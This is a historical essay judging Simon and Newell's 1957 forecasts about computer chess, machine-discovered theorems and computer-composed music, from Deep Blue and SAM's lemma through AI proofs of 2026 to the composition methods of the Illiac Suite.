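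The forecast for 1967 was wrong even with its "unless" clause. In formal logic, "A unless B" is true whenever B is true, so if FIDE's rules did bar machines that year, the forecast would have come true even if nobody had ever written a chess program. Simon and Newell must instead have meant a computer that was good enough to be champion but that the authorities would not allow to play for the title. The best program of 1967 would have had no hope in a state championship open to strong players, let alone a world qualifier, so the rules made no difference to the outcome.

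Simon and Newell's exception for rules that bar computers from competition matters more for the later possible dates of fulfillment. Once programs could beat every human player, only the rules and customs of the championship kept them from the title. The forecast can therefore count as fulfilled even though no computer has been champion. The most natural date is May 1997, when a computer first won a match against the world's best player. If the opponent must be the undisputed champion, the date is 2006.

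### Simon's explanation for the delay

Simon conceded that his chess forecast was wrong three years before Deep Blue won. He told Stewart in June 1994 that he had been "off by a factor of four", and that a computer would need 40 years to become champion instead of ten. This new forecast was good, since the match in New York ended about 39½ years after the banquet. It was also much easier to make, because by 1994 computers had been beating grandmasters in tournaments for several years.

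His alibi, as he called it, was that he had found the field so exciting that he expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came. The early history largely supports this. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 of a great investment of time and energy, but the programs he listed came from a handful of small groups. Greenblatt's progress in the two months before his first tournament, and over the rest of that year, suggests how much others could have done earlier had more of them tried. When the Association for Computing Machinery held the first United States championship for programs in 1970, only six entered. According to Schaeffer, Marsland had been working on one of them in his spare time. Students at Northwestern University wrote the winning program, and Greenblatt did not enter, partly because he was busy.

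The explanation is weaker for the years after 1970. The tournament became an annual event, and programmers shared their ideas there and copied one another's improvements. Progress was faster than before, but they still needed another 27 years. Schaeffer quotes a summary of the main advances by Monroe Newborn, one of the organizers. Some were methods of search that a larger effort might well have produced sooner:

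- **Alpha-beta search:** drop a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined. Newell, Shaw and Simon used an approximation to this in the 1950s.
- **Hash tables:** store the positions already examined, so that the program need not analyze them again when it reaches them by another order of moves.
- **Iterative deepening:** search one move deep, then two, then three, and use each result to decide which moves to examine first in the next round. Newborn says that this took programs from weak class A, a good amateur standard, almost to master level in a year or two.

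The other advances Newborn lists were in hardware, first special-purpose chess circuits and then many computers searching in parallel. Deep Blue relied heavily on both, and examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for an average move. If each position took only one operation, the same search would have taken two weeks at the JOHNNIAC's speed and twenty minutes on a computer a thousand times faster. A real program uses far more than one operation per position. More chess programmers could not have made up for this difference in speed by 1967.

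Simon might have answered that a program with enough knowledge of chess would not have needed so large a search. He made a version of this argument in 1997 with Toshinori Munakata, a computer scientist at Cleveland State University. Deep Blue lost its first match with Kasparov in 1996, and IBM doubled its speed before the second. Simon and Munakata estimated that the machine effectively had four or five continuations to follow at each step, so searching one step further would take four or five times as long, and doubling the speed would add at most half a step. Yet the grandmasters who watched thought that Deep Blue played quite differently in the second match, particularly in adapting its play to the kind of position on the board.

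Simon and Munakata therefore attributed most of the improvement to added knowledge. The machine had a large store of openings and better estimates of a position's value. Above all, it could recognize patterns and adjust its valuations to them, so that a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. Simon and Munakata noted that human experts rely on the same sorts of knowledge and choose good moves after considering almost certainly no more than 1,000 possibilities.

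Their arithmetic is sound, and it makes speed an unlikely explanation for a marked change in style. The scores add little to the case, because chance alone could account for Deep Blue's rise from two points in 1996 to three and a half in 1997 in such short matches. More importantly, the argument concerns only one year's improvement, so it doesn't show that knowledge mattered more than speed in bringing a computer to Kasparov's level. Seirawan, in his half of the article, credited brute calculation. Without its enormous search, Deep Blue would probably have been well short of Kasparov, because, as Simon and Munakata acknowledged, it was still far behind people at recognizing patterns.

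The forecast required a computer to be champion but did not specify how it should choose its moves, so none of this affects the verdict. It does affect Simon's alibi, which is stronger if a program could have become champion with knowledge and little search. The chess master Hans Berliner doubted that one could have. In the recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki, he says there was no hope of a program that played in the human style until neural networks could learn for themselves, since no person could adjust so much chess knowledge by hand. He also doubted that anyone would try again after the success of brute force. DeepMind did, and in 2017 announced AlphaZero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. It beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. But DeepMind used thousands of specialized processors to train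 it, so this approach, too, depended on hardware that nobody could have built in 1967.

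## The forecast of an important new theorem

The verdict on Simon and Newell's second forecast depends more on how one reads a few words than the chess verdict does, because theorems have no equivalent of the ratings that show how far MacHack VI was from the title. The forecast required a computer to "discover and prove" an "important" and "new" theorem by November 1967. No computer had done all of that by the deadline. One program came close enough in 1966 to satisfy a lenient reader, but none satisfied a strict reader until the summer of 2026.

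### The four conditions

"Prove" is the forecast's easiest condition to check, because one can check a proof line by line. "New" is nearly as easy. It means that nobody had proved the theorem before, so a new proof of an old theorem does not count. "Important" is a matter of judgment, but mathematicians often show that they consider a problem important before anyone solves it, by working on it for decades or offering a prize. These earlier judgments are the best evidence of importance, because admiration for the machine cannot have influenced them.

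The word "discover" is difficult to interpret. In a narrow sense, a computer discovers a theorem only if it comes up with the statement itself. In a broad sense, it also discovers a theorem when it finds out that somebody else's conjecture is true. But the broad sense adds nothing to "prove" and "new", since whoever first proves a conjecture also finds out that it is true. Simon and Newell used both verbs, so a strict reading should take the narrow sense. Oddly, a computer could then settle the most famous conjecture in mathematics and still not fulfill the forecast.

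### Logic and geometry programs of the 1950s

The Logic Theorist produced one proof that its makers thought worth publishing, a shorter proof of theorem \*2.85 of *Principia Mathematica* than Whitehead and Russell had printed. The theorem is that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the proof for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* and listed the program as an author. According to McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*, the journal declined the article, reportedly because a new proof of such an elementary theorem was not worth printing. In the 1994 interview with Stewart, Simon recalled that Russell replied to news of the program's work by saying that he and Whitehead could have saved ten years of their lives if they had heard of it earlier.

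The journal's reason is useful for scoring the forecast, whether or not its decision was right. The proof was new, but the theorem had been in print since 1910 and was a minor step even then. The program had also found the proof before the banquet, so Simon and Newell can hardly have been referring to it when they forecast what a computer would do in the next ten years.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which ran at IBM in 1959, worked backward from its goal much as the Logic Theorist did. It also used a diagram of each problem, and did not try to prove two angles equal if they were plainly unequal in the diagram. People supplied the theorems it proved, which were of the kind found in high-school textbooks. The proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image goes back to Pappus of Alexandria in the fourth century. Marvin Minsky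 seems to have rediscovered it in 1956 while working through the method of such a program by hand, though some later writers credit Gelernter's program with it as an original proof.

Hao Wang, a logician who spent the summer of 1958 at IBM, saw little need for heuristics. In the branch of logic that the Logic Theorist covered, mechanical procedures can always determine whether an expression is a theorem. Wang programmed an efficient one, and it proved more than 200 theorems from the opening chapters of *Principia* in a few minutes, whereas the Logic Theorist had proved 38 out of 52.

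Another of Wang's programs is more relevant to the word "discover", because it formed its own propositions and kept the theorems that passed a test meant to exclude trivial ones. Some of these had probably never appeared in print. But new theorems are easy to produce in a system where a machine can test any expression for truth, and none of Wang's mattered to mathematicians. His program shows that a machine can easily discover and prove new theorems if they don't have to be important.

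### SAM's lemma

The strongest candidate from before the deadline came from the Applied Logic Corporation, a small company in Princeton. In *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics*, Bennett, Easton and colleagues (1967) describe a series of five programs, SAM I to SAM V, that they wrote there with military research money. SAM stands for semi-automated mathematics, and their aim was for a mathematician and a machine to get results together that neither could get alone. SAM II left every step of a proof to the user and only checked it. By September 1966, SAM V could do much more, using a routine called AUTO-LOGIC.

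AUTO-LOGIC took a list of axioms from the user, combined formulas to produce new ones, simplified these using the formulas it already had, and discarded any that were trivial. A user who wanted to prove a particular theorem could add its negation to the list, and AUTO-LOGIC would look for a contradiction. It could also run without a target theorem. From axioms for a group (a basic structure in algebra) that stated only that inverses act from the left, it derived that the same inverses also act from the right. The formulas appeared on a screen that changed every second. The user could stop the run with a light pen, delete formulas that seemed distracting, and add others.

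The experiment that produced the lemma concerned lattices. A lattice is a partially ordered set in which any two elements, a and b, have a join and a meet. The join, a ∨ b, is the smallest element that lies above both of them, and the meet, a ∧ b, is the largest that lies below both. For example, a point in a plane, the straight lines through that point, and the plane itself form a lattice. Any two different lines have the plane as their join and the point as their meet.

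Here the point is the smallest element of all, called 0, and the plane is the largest, called 1. Two elements are complements if their join is 1 and their meet is 0. Each line is thus a complement of every other line, and an element can have many complements. This lattice is also modular, which means that whenever p lies below q,

p ∨ (m ∧ q) = (p ∨ m) ∧ q

for every element m.

The mathematician Robert Bumcrot had proved that if a ∨ b and a ∧ b have complements in a modular lattice with a 0 and a 1, then a and b have complements too. He left a related question open: if a and b have only one complement each, and a ∨ b and a ∧ b have complements, must a ∨ b and a ∧ b also have only one complement each?

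A mathematician who knew the inner workings of SAM V, evidently Francis Oglesby, was leading it through the elementary theory of modular lattices. He wanted to see whether it could reach Bumcrot's published theorems, and hoped to try the open question later. Well before he expected to be ready to try it, he noticed that AUTO-LOGIC had derived a formula that answered the question. He had already made some effort to answer it himself but had not seen the key steps.

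In its tidied form the formula is as follows. Let r be any complement of a ∨ b, and s any complement of a ∧ b. Define

x = r ∨ (s ∧ b) and y = r ∨ (s ∧ a).

Then x is a complement of a, and y is a complement of b. SAM's lemma is that x ∧ y = r.

The answer to Bumcrot's question follows almost immediately from this. If a and b have only one complement each, then x and y must be those complements, whichever r is chosen. Every complement of a ∨ b therefore equals the same element, x ∧ y, so a ∨ b has only one complement. Exchanging joins and meets in the argument proves the same for a ∧ b. Bennett and colleagues credit the resulting theorem to "Oglesby, SAM V".

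The lemma is not deep. Argonne National Laboratory (1986) put it in a collection of test problems for theorem-proving programs, and a file in the software archive Netlib (1988) contains a proof by one of them, OTTER. The program took 223 seconds, in which it generated 20,182 formulas and kept 300. The main steps of its proof are short:

1. (a ∨ b) ∧ x = s ∧ b, by the modular law, because s ∧ b lies below a ∨ b and the meet of r with a ∨ b is 0.
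2. (s ∧ a) ∧ x = 0. Since s ∧ a also lies below a ∨ b, step 1 reduces the left side to (s ∧ a) ∧ (s ∧ b), which is the meet of s with its complement a ∧ b.
3. x ∧ y = r, by the modular law again, because r lies below x and step 2 removes the remaining term.

OTTER ran without human guidance, but people supplied the statement it had to prove. SAM V's task was harder in that respect, because nobody had stated the lemma when the program first derived it. How much of the discovery belongs to the program is less clear. Oglesby chose the subject and the axioms and steered the run, and the elements x and y came from Bumcrot's paper. Bennett and colleagues print only later versions of the proof, shortened with hindsight, and in one of these the user defines x and y at the start. They also acknowledge that SAM V could not detect the implications of many of the formulas it proved. Oglesby, not the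 program, recognized the lemma as the answer to a question.

Still, the program derived and proved a statement that no person had thought of, and the statement settled a question that a mathematician had published as open. This is most of what Simon and Newell forecast, but the result lacked the importance they predicted. Bennett and colleagues call the lemma "an important result", but the reasons they give all concern the automation of mathematics. In lattice theory, the lemma answered a follow-up question from a single paper.

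SAM V had produced the lemma by 30 September 1966, more than a year before the deadline, though Guard, Oglesby and colleagues (1969) did not describe the work in a journal until January 1969, in *Semi-automated mathematics*. The program did not lead quickly to anything more independent. The group's next report, Bennett, Guard and colleagues (1968), has the same title as the last one, including the word "semi-automated".

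### Simon's verdict in 1994

Simon told Stewart in 1994 that all of the 1957 forecasts except the one about chess had come true within the ten years, allowing only for a quibble about the word "most" in the psychology forecast. But he restated the theorem forecast as "a significant mathematical theorem would be proved by a computer". Although "significant" is a fair substitute for "important", the restatement omits the conditions that the computer must discover the theorem and that the theorem must be new.

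The omissions make the forecast much easier to fulfill, because a computer could do so by proving a well-known textbook theorem again. Only the word "significant" would then have kept the Logic Theorist from fulfilling the forecast more than a year before Simon made it. The change favored Simon, but it was probably innocent, since he was speaking from memory about a speech he had given 37 years earlier.

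He did not name the theorem he had in mind, and Stewart challenged him about the music but not about this claim. SAM's lemma would have been his best example. He may just as well have meant the many theorems from *Principia* that programs had proved by 1960. Those would satisfy neither the forecast nor, on most people's understanding of "significant", his own restatement of it.

### The four-color theorem and the Robbins conjecture

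For thirty years after the deadline, the best-known theorems that computers helped to prove were all conjectures people had stated. Francis Guthrie suggested in 1852 that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976. The theorem was new and important, but Appel and Haken had themselves worked out how to reduce the infinite number of possible maps to fewer than 2,000 arrangements of countries. The computer then checked the arrangements, which was far too much work to do by hand.

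A computer did find the proof of the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain set of three equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the question without success and passed it on to students and visitors. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne, proved that the equations are enough, after about eight days of computing. Steve Winker had earlier shown that proving a simpler statement would be sufficient, and EQP proved that statement. Because a person had posed the problem, the result also fails a strict reading of the forecast. Its importance is debatable, since good mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for sixty years but not much else depended on it.

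Little followed from either success. Long after both, Avigad wrote in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* that he was still surprised the technology had had "almost no impact on mathematics to date", although he thought this was about to change.

### The first results of 2025 and 2026

Large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text, brought about the change in about a year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Those problems already had known answers, so the models proved no new results there.

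Many of the first open problems that AI solved came from a website that lists 1,179 conjectures by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that AI tools had helped to solve around 50 of them by late March 2026, in some cases with almost no human involvement. Some problems listed as open had already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them because people had rediscovered or checked an old solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the early successes as minor problems, and the list as ranging from curiosities to central questions of number theory.

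By July 2026 there was little doubt that AI had produced important mathematical results. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that AI had by then independently made significant contributions to research, citing the unit distance problem as an example. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and at the AI company Anthropic, used Anthropic's model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, from 1939, was that if a polynomial map changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map can always reverse it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof.

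OpenAI followed in August with solutions to ten major open problems. According to the company's account, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments at a cost equivalent to about $2,000 for all ten. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model later put them into a formal language that a computer can check.

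### A theorem nobody had asked for

In all these cases people had set the question. The result that best fits the 1957 wording also came in August 2026. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the values at which the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Claude did not resolve it, but in the attempt it proved a different theorem about the same subject, which Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct of the request. Claude then offered to write a paper on its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

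Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, reviewed the argument and worked out how it related to earlier research. Meanwhile, Claude and another staff member, Eric Easley, translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. The translation passed a standard test of whether a Lean proof establishes what it is supposed to.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* is useful evidence of the theorem's importance because the article was written to play down the news. It says that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution, but calls the theorem significant progress on a related problem and the first major advance by AI on the distribution of prime numbers.

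A person started Claude on the subject, and the theorem extends work by other mathematicians, but these objections apply equally to most theorems that people discover. A doctoral student who fails to solve the adviser's problem but proves something else along the way has still discovered that second result.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the results around it

The most famous problems were solved in the next three months. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that the results were fully formulated in Lean. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000.

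On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given a model some 4,000 open problems, so about one in eleven yielded a result. Of these results, 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42 percent. It had to withdraw three proofs within days and repair 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They judge at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

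Mathematicians' reactions that week, collected in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), are also evidence of whether the results were important. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favorite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems and called the solutions deeply creative. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but argues in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this is the wrong test, since mathematicians who understood the new ideas would go on to do other things with them. He is right at least for the purposes of Simon and Newell's forecast, which required the theorem to be important but not necessarily useful.

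Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his statement on how he and Claude divided the work. By his account, he started them on combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In July, forecasters had expected the proof in the 2040s, and a week before its release they expected it in about 2035. Their error was the opposite of Simon and Newell's, who had expected an important new theorem too early.

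The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Nobody could check so much by reading it, so volunteers checked it by machine. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they did within a day:

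- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

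No version of the proof for human readers exists yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians may reasonably feel that they have learned less than they hoped. But the forecast required a proof, whether or not anyone could understand it.

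The Riemann hypothesis is far more important than SAM's lemma, but the lemma meets one of the four conditions better, because SAM V produced the statement as well as the proof. Alpöge and Claude proved a statement that was 167 years old. In both cases a mathematician chose the approach and a machine found steps that he had not seen.

The case for importance does not depend on any single theorem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a 2 December post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) writes that within a few months AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems, and that this is unprecedented in the history of science. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent. Some of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis above all, were famous long before any machine attempted them, which is good evidence that AI was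 proving important theorems, though not that it was discovering them in the narrow sense.

### The first dates of fulfillment

The table applies the four conditions to the main candidates, with "discover" in its narrow sense.

| Candidate | Did the machine discover the statement? | Did it find the proof? | New? | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, theorem *2.85 (before the banquet) | No | Yes | Only the proof | No |
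| Gelernter's geometry program (1959) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wang's logic programs (1958–1960) | Some statements | Yes | Some | No |
| SAM's lemma (1966) | Mostly | Yes, with a person guiding it | Yes | No |
| Four-color theorem (1976) | No | No, it checked cases | Yes | Yes |
| Robbins conjecture (1996) | No | Yes, after a human simplification | Yes | Debatable |
| Jacobian conjecture, disproof (July 2026) | No | Yes, with Alpöge | Yes | Yes |
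| Claude's unrequested theorem (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes problem (September 2026) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | No | Yes, with Alpöge | Yes | Yes |

On the lenient reading, the forecast came true, narrowly, with SAM's lemma, in September 1966 at the latest. That reading ignores the word "important" altogether and overlooks Oglesby's part in the work. Someone who is willing to ignore "important" but not Oglesby's part should say that the forecast failed at its deadline, and I find it hard to call that unreasonable.

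On the strict reading, the forecast came true in August 2026, almost 69 years after the banquet. This date rests on a single theorem. A reader who takes "discover" in the broad sense can count the unit distance problem or the Jacobian conjecture, which makes the date at most a few months earlier. The date moves back to 1996 only for a reader who also considers the Robbins conjecture important.

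## How the Illiac Suite was composed and judged

Simon counted the music forecast as a success because of two pieces composed on computers at the University of Illinois. The better known is the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet by Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson. They finished it by the end of November 1956, almost a year before Simon presented his ten-year forecast to the banquet audience.

Hiller (1924–1994) was a chemist who had also trained in music. He studied counterpoint with the composer Milton Babbitt in his first year as an undergraduate at Princeton, and later studied composition with Roger Sessions before taking his doctorate in chemistry there in 1947. At Illinois he used the ILLIAC computer in research on synthetic rubber, modeling its long molecules as paths of random steps through space. In a 1983 interview excerpted by Bewley (2004), in *Lejaren A. Hiller*, he recalled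 realizing that such a program would write counterpoint if he replaced the rules for carbon bonds with rules of composition. He brought in Isaacson, who had worked on the same kind of program, and they started in September 1955. They used the machine at night, and Hiller called the project a "bootleg job".

### Random numbers as notes

Counterpoint is the art of combining melodies so that they sound good together. In its simplest form, called first species, the melodies move note against note. Johann Joseph Fux set out rules for counterpoint in a 1725 textbook, basing them on the music of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina. That is presumably why Simon told his audience that the ILLIAC used Palestrina's counterpoint.

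Hiller and Isaacson (1959) explain in *Experimental Music* that they numbered the white notes of two octaves of the piano from 0 to 14. The computer produced random numbers in this range, at up to about a thousand a second, and checked each one with a series of arithmetical tests that stood for the rules. If a note passed every test, the computer stored it. Otherwise, it drew another.

Hiller and Isaacson show where the numbers came from with an example that starts with the fraction 0.2718. Multiplying it by seven gives 1.9026, and the whole number, 1, is the first random digit. Multiplying the remaining 0.9026 by seven gives 6.3182, so the second digit is 6. Repeating the step produces the sequence 1, 6, 2, 1, 4, 0, 6, 6, 6, 2, 4, 5, 1.

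If the digits 0 to 6 stand for the notes C, D, E, F, G, A and B, these thirteen digits are enough to compose a short tune. In this example, the tune has seven notes and must begin and end on C, so the program has to find the five in between. The tune must also follow two of Hiller and Isaacson's other rules. After a leap, which is any move wider than a step to the neighboring note, the melody must repeat a note or move by step. No note may occur three times in a row.

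| Digits drawn | Notes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | Kept: a step up from the opening C |
| 6 | B | Kept: a leap, but not after another leap |
| 2, 1, 4, 0 | E, D, G, C | Rejected: each would be a second leap in a row |
| 6 | B | Kept: a repeated note |
| 6, 6 | B, B | Rejected: each would be a third B |
| 2 | E | Kept: a leap after a repeated note |
| 4, 5 | G, A | Rejected: each would be a second leap in a row |
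| 1 | D | Kept: a step down |

With the final C, the tune is C, D, B, B, E, D, C. It obeys the rules but doesn't sound like Palestrina. The rules only exclude notes and don't rank the acceptable ones, so the choice among those is random.

The program could also get stuck. If the tune had been one note shorter, the final C would have had to follow the E directly, making a leap after a leap. No other ending is allowed, so no draw could have succeeded. After fifty failed attempts, Hiller and Isaacson's program erased what it had composed and started again. The limit meant that it might discard a piece it could have continued. If only one of the fifteen notes was acceptable, fifty random draws would miss it about 3 percent of the time.

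Hiller and Isaacson thought this method was closer to how a composer works than their first one, which discarded the whole melody at the first mistake. A composer also tries notes and erases them, but can hear which ones are worth trying. Hiller and Isaacson acknowledged this difference, writing that composers traditionally rely on an "aural sensibility", while a computer has only as much of it as someone has put into rules.

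### The four movements

Each movement of the suite presents the results of one experiment, in the order in which Hiller and Isaacson carried them out.

The first movement progresses from single melodies to two-part and then four-part writing. The computer produced fifty single melodies of each length from three to twelve notes, and Hiller and Isaacson used every tenth one. They applied only a few of Fux's rules at this stage. In an early four-part run, the computer unexpectedly kept repeating the same note, because this solved many of the difficulties of fitting the voices together, and they had to add a rule against it. The whole movement stays in C major. Hiller and Isaacson described the effect as static but "not necessarily unpleasant".

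For the second movement they rewrote the program with sixteen rules, enough for essentially correct four-part counterpoint. The computer composed one chord at a time, from the cello up to the first violin, and checked all six pairs of voices for forbidden combinations. The movement begins with random white notes. They added the rules in stages until all sixteen applied, so a listener can hear the music gradually change from a muddle into something like church music.

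Hiller and Isaacson then turned to a modern style. The third movement uses all twelve notes of the octave, the black keys on a piano as well as the white. The computer also chose rhythms, loudness and ways of playing, such as plucking the strings. The pitches are completely random in some passages and follow three simple rules in others. The movement ends with examples of tone rows, which are orderings of the twelve notes that many twentieth-century composers based their pieces on.

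Hiller and Isaacson noticed that the old style had been harder to program than the new one, because it leaves less to chance. For the same reason, a computer's modern music is harder to judge. A wrong note stands out in Palestrina's style, but in a dissonant piece without a key, even an experienced listener may be unable to tell a random note from a deliberate one.

In the fourth movement Hiller and Isaacson replaced the rules of counterpoint with probabilities. They gave each interval, or distance between successive notes, two weights from 1 to 13. One was higher for intervals that sound harmonious, the other for smaller intervals. In some passages the chance of each interval is fixed. With the harmonic weights, which add up to 91, a major third has a weight of 9, so it turns up about 10 percent of the time.

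Other passages are Markov chains of intervals, in which the chance of each interval depends on the one before it. Hiller and Isaacson subtracted 1 from the weight of the previous interval and added the result to every weight. After a repeated note, which has the top weight of 13, every weight rises by 12, so the chances become more nearly equal. After a tritone, the harsh interval from F to B, the weights don't change because its weight is 1. The table gives the chances for five of the thirteen intervals.

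| Next interval | Harmonic weight | Chance after a repeated note | Chance after a tritone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated note | 13 | 10.1% | 14.3% |
| Fifth | 11 | 9.3% | 12.1% |
| Major third | 9 | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| Minor second | 3 | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Tritone | 1 | 5.3% | 1.1% |

A tritone is nearly five times as likely after a repeated note as after another tritone, so harsh and smooth intervals tend to alternate. But each interval in a chain like this depends only on the one before it, so the melody cannot return to a theme. It also has no key, because nothing pulls it back to its starting note. For the closing section, Hiller and Isaacson therefore made the notes on the strong beats depend on the opening C instead of on the previous note. They also narrowed the choices every two measures until only C was left. This ending is the only self-contained musical structure in the suite that the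 computer produced in full.

### What people decided

The forecast required that a computer "write" the music, but people did a good deal of the work on the *Illiac Suite*. Hiller and Isaacson chose the styles, the rules, the weights, the instruments and the plan of each movement. In their foreword for performers in the published score, *Illiac Suite for String Quartet* (1957), they wrote that their only arranging was to choose the form of the movements and the tempos and to shift some parts by an octave.

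According to their book, they also chose the meters, added the loudness markings in the fourth movement, silenced two of the four instruments in parts of it, and put in a few plucked chords. The fourth movement is less of a quartet than it looks, because the program composed single melodies without regard to one another and Hiller and Isaacson copied them out for several instruments at once.

None of this seems enough to disqualify the piece. The computer picked nearly all the notes, and a composer who follows a textbook's rules in a form that somebody else has prescribed still writes the music. Hiller and Isaacson had far more output than they could use, and they selected from it at random or by a fixed rule, such as taking every tenth melody, rather than by ear. The suite is therefore a fair sample of what the program could do, though duller than a suite of the best results would have been.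 They warned readers of the score that it was a "laboratory notebook" and not primarily a work of art.

### The premiere and the reaction

A quartet first performed the suite on 9 August 1956 in a lounge of the student union at Urbana, according to the University of Illinois. The players were Robert Swenson, the cellist of the university's resident quartet, and three graduate students, Sanford Reuning, Peggy Andrix and George Andrix. They played the first three movements, without the tone rows that now end the third. Hiller and Isaacson had not yet composed the fourth.

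The United Press news agency put out a story the next day that many newspapers printed, and the *Washington Post* published "'Brain' Makes like Bach for Scientists" on 2 September. The magazine *Musical America* ran an item that month called "By the Numbers". On 19 September the *Wall Street Journal* mentioned music in a report on a computing convention in Los Angeles, where Hiller and Isaacson had presented their work. Hiller and Isaacson attributed the attention to novelty, and most of it came from reporters writing about the machine rather than critics reviewing the quartet.

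Composers were divided. Babbitt had encouraged Hiller when the work was still only a few experiments, calling it "an interesting idea". Vladimir Ussachevsky, a composer of electronic music at Columbia University, traveled to Urbana to learn about it and then helped get the score published. Iannis Xenakis, who was working in Paris on his own ways of composing with probabilities, wrote to Hiller in April 1962 to ask for a copy of the book. All three were interested in the method, but their interest does not show that they thought the music had considerable aesthetic value.

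Hiller remembered the musical world as generally hostile. He told an interviewer in 1983 that he had become famous and at the same moment been typecast as a chemist who had blundered into music and "probably wouldn't know how to resolve a dominant seventh chord". It took him years to live this down, even though he moved to the university's music department in 1958. His account is one-sided, and he had reason to feel aggrieved. But if critics had accepted his quartet as valuable, he would be unlikely to remember its reception this way.

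### The Computer Cantata and its contemporaries

Simon's other example, the *Computer Cantata*, is in one respect better evidence for the forecast than the quartet, because it dates from after the banquet. Simon credited it to Hiller and Isaacson, but Hiller composed it with Robert Baker, who had designed MUSICOMP, a set of programs that let composers assemble their own programs from ready-made parts. The piece is usually dated 1963, though Ames (1987), in *Automated Composition in Retrospect*, gives 1962. It combined the methods of the *Illiac Suite* with others taken almost whole from *Structures*, Pierre Boulez's work for two pianos.

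In an article that Ames quotes, Hiller and Baker said their main purpose in writing the piece was to demonstrate how flexible MUSICOMP was. They added that some of the procedures they used had proved of "greater esthetic value than others" and that many could be improved.

Other computer music was available to critics before the deadline. Some of it was older than the forecast:

- In late 1955 two programmers, Caplin and Prinz, had a computer play a musical dice game attributed to Mozart, according to a chronology by MIT OpenCourseWare.
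- Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho of the Burroughs company programmed a computer to compose popular songs by choosing notes at random and testing them. Their "Push Button Bertha" was first broadcast on 15 July 1956, a few weeks before the concert in Urbana.

The more ambitious pieces came in the 1960s, and several of their composers were more clearly trying to make art than Hiller and Isaacson had been. James Tenney, who had studied at Urbana, composed his *Stochastic String Quartet* (1963) with a program that chose each note's qualities at random around averages, which he raised and lowered to shape the piece. Herbert Brün, who taught at Urbana, used MUSICOMP for *Sonoriferous Loops* (1964) and *Non-Sequitur VI* (1966). In the first, his program chose the rhythms and pitches, and Brün added the tempos and loudness by hand. John Myhill, a philosopher and mathematician also at Urbana, contributed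 a short scherzo for tape in 1965. Pierre Barbaud had been presenting computer-composed pieces in Paris since 1960.

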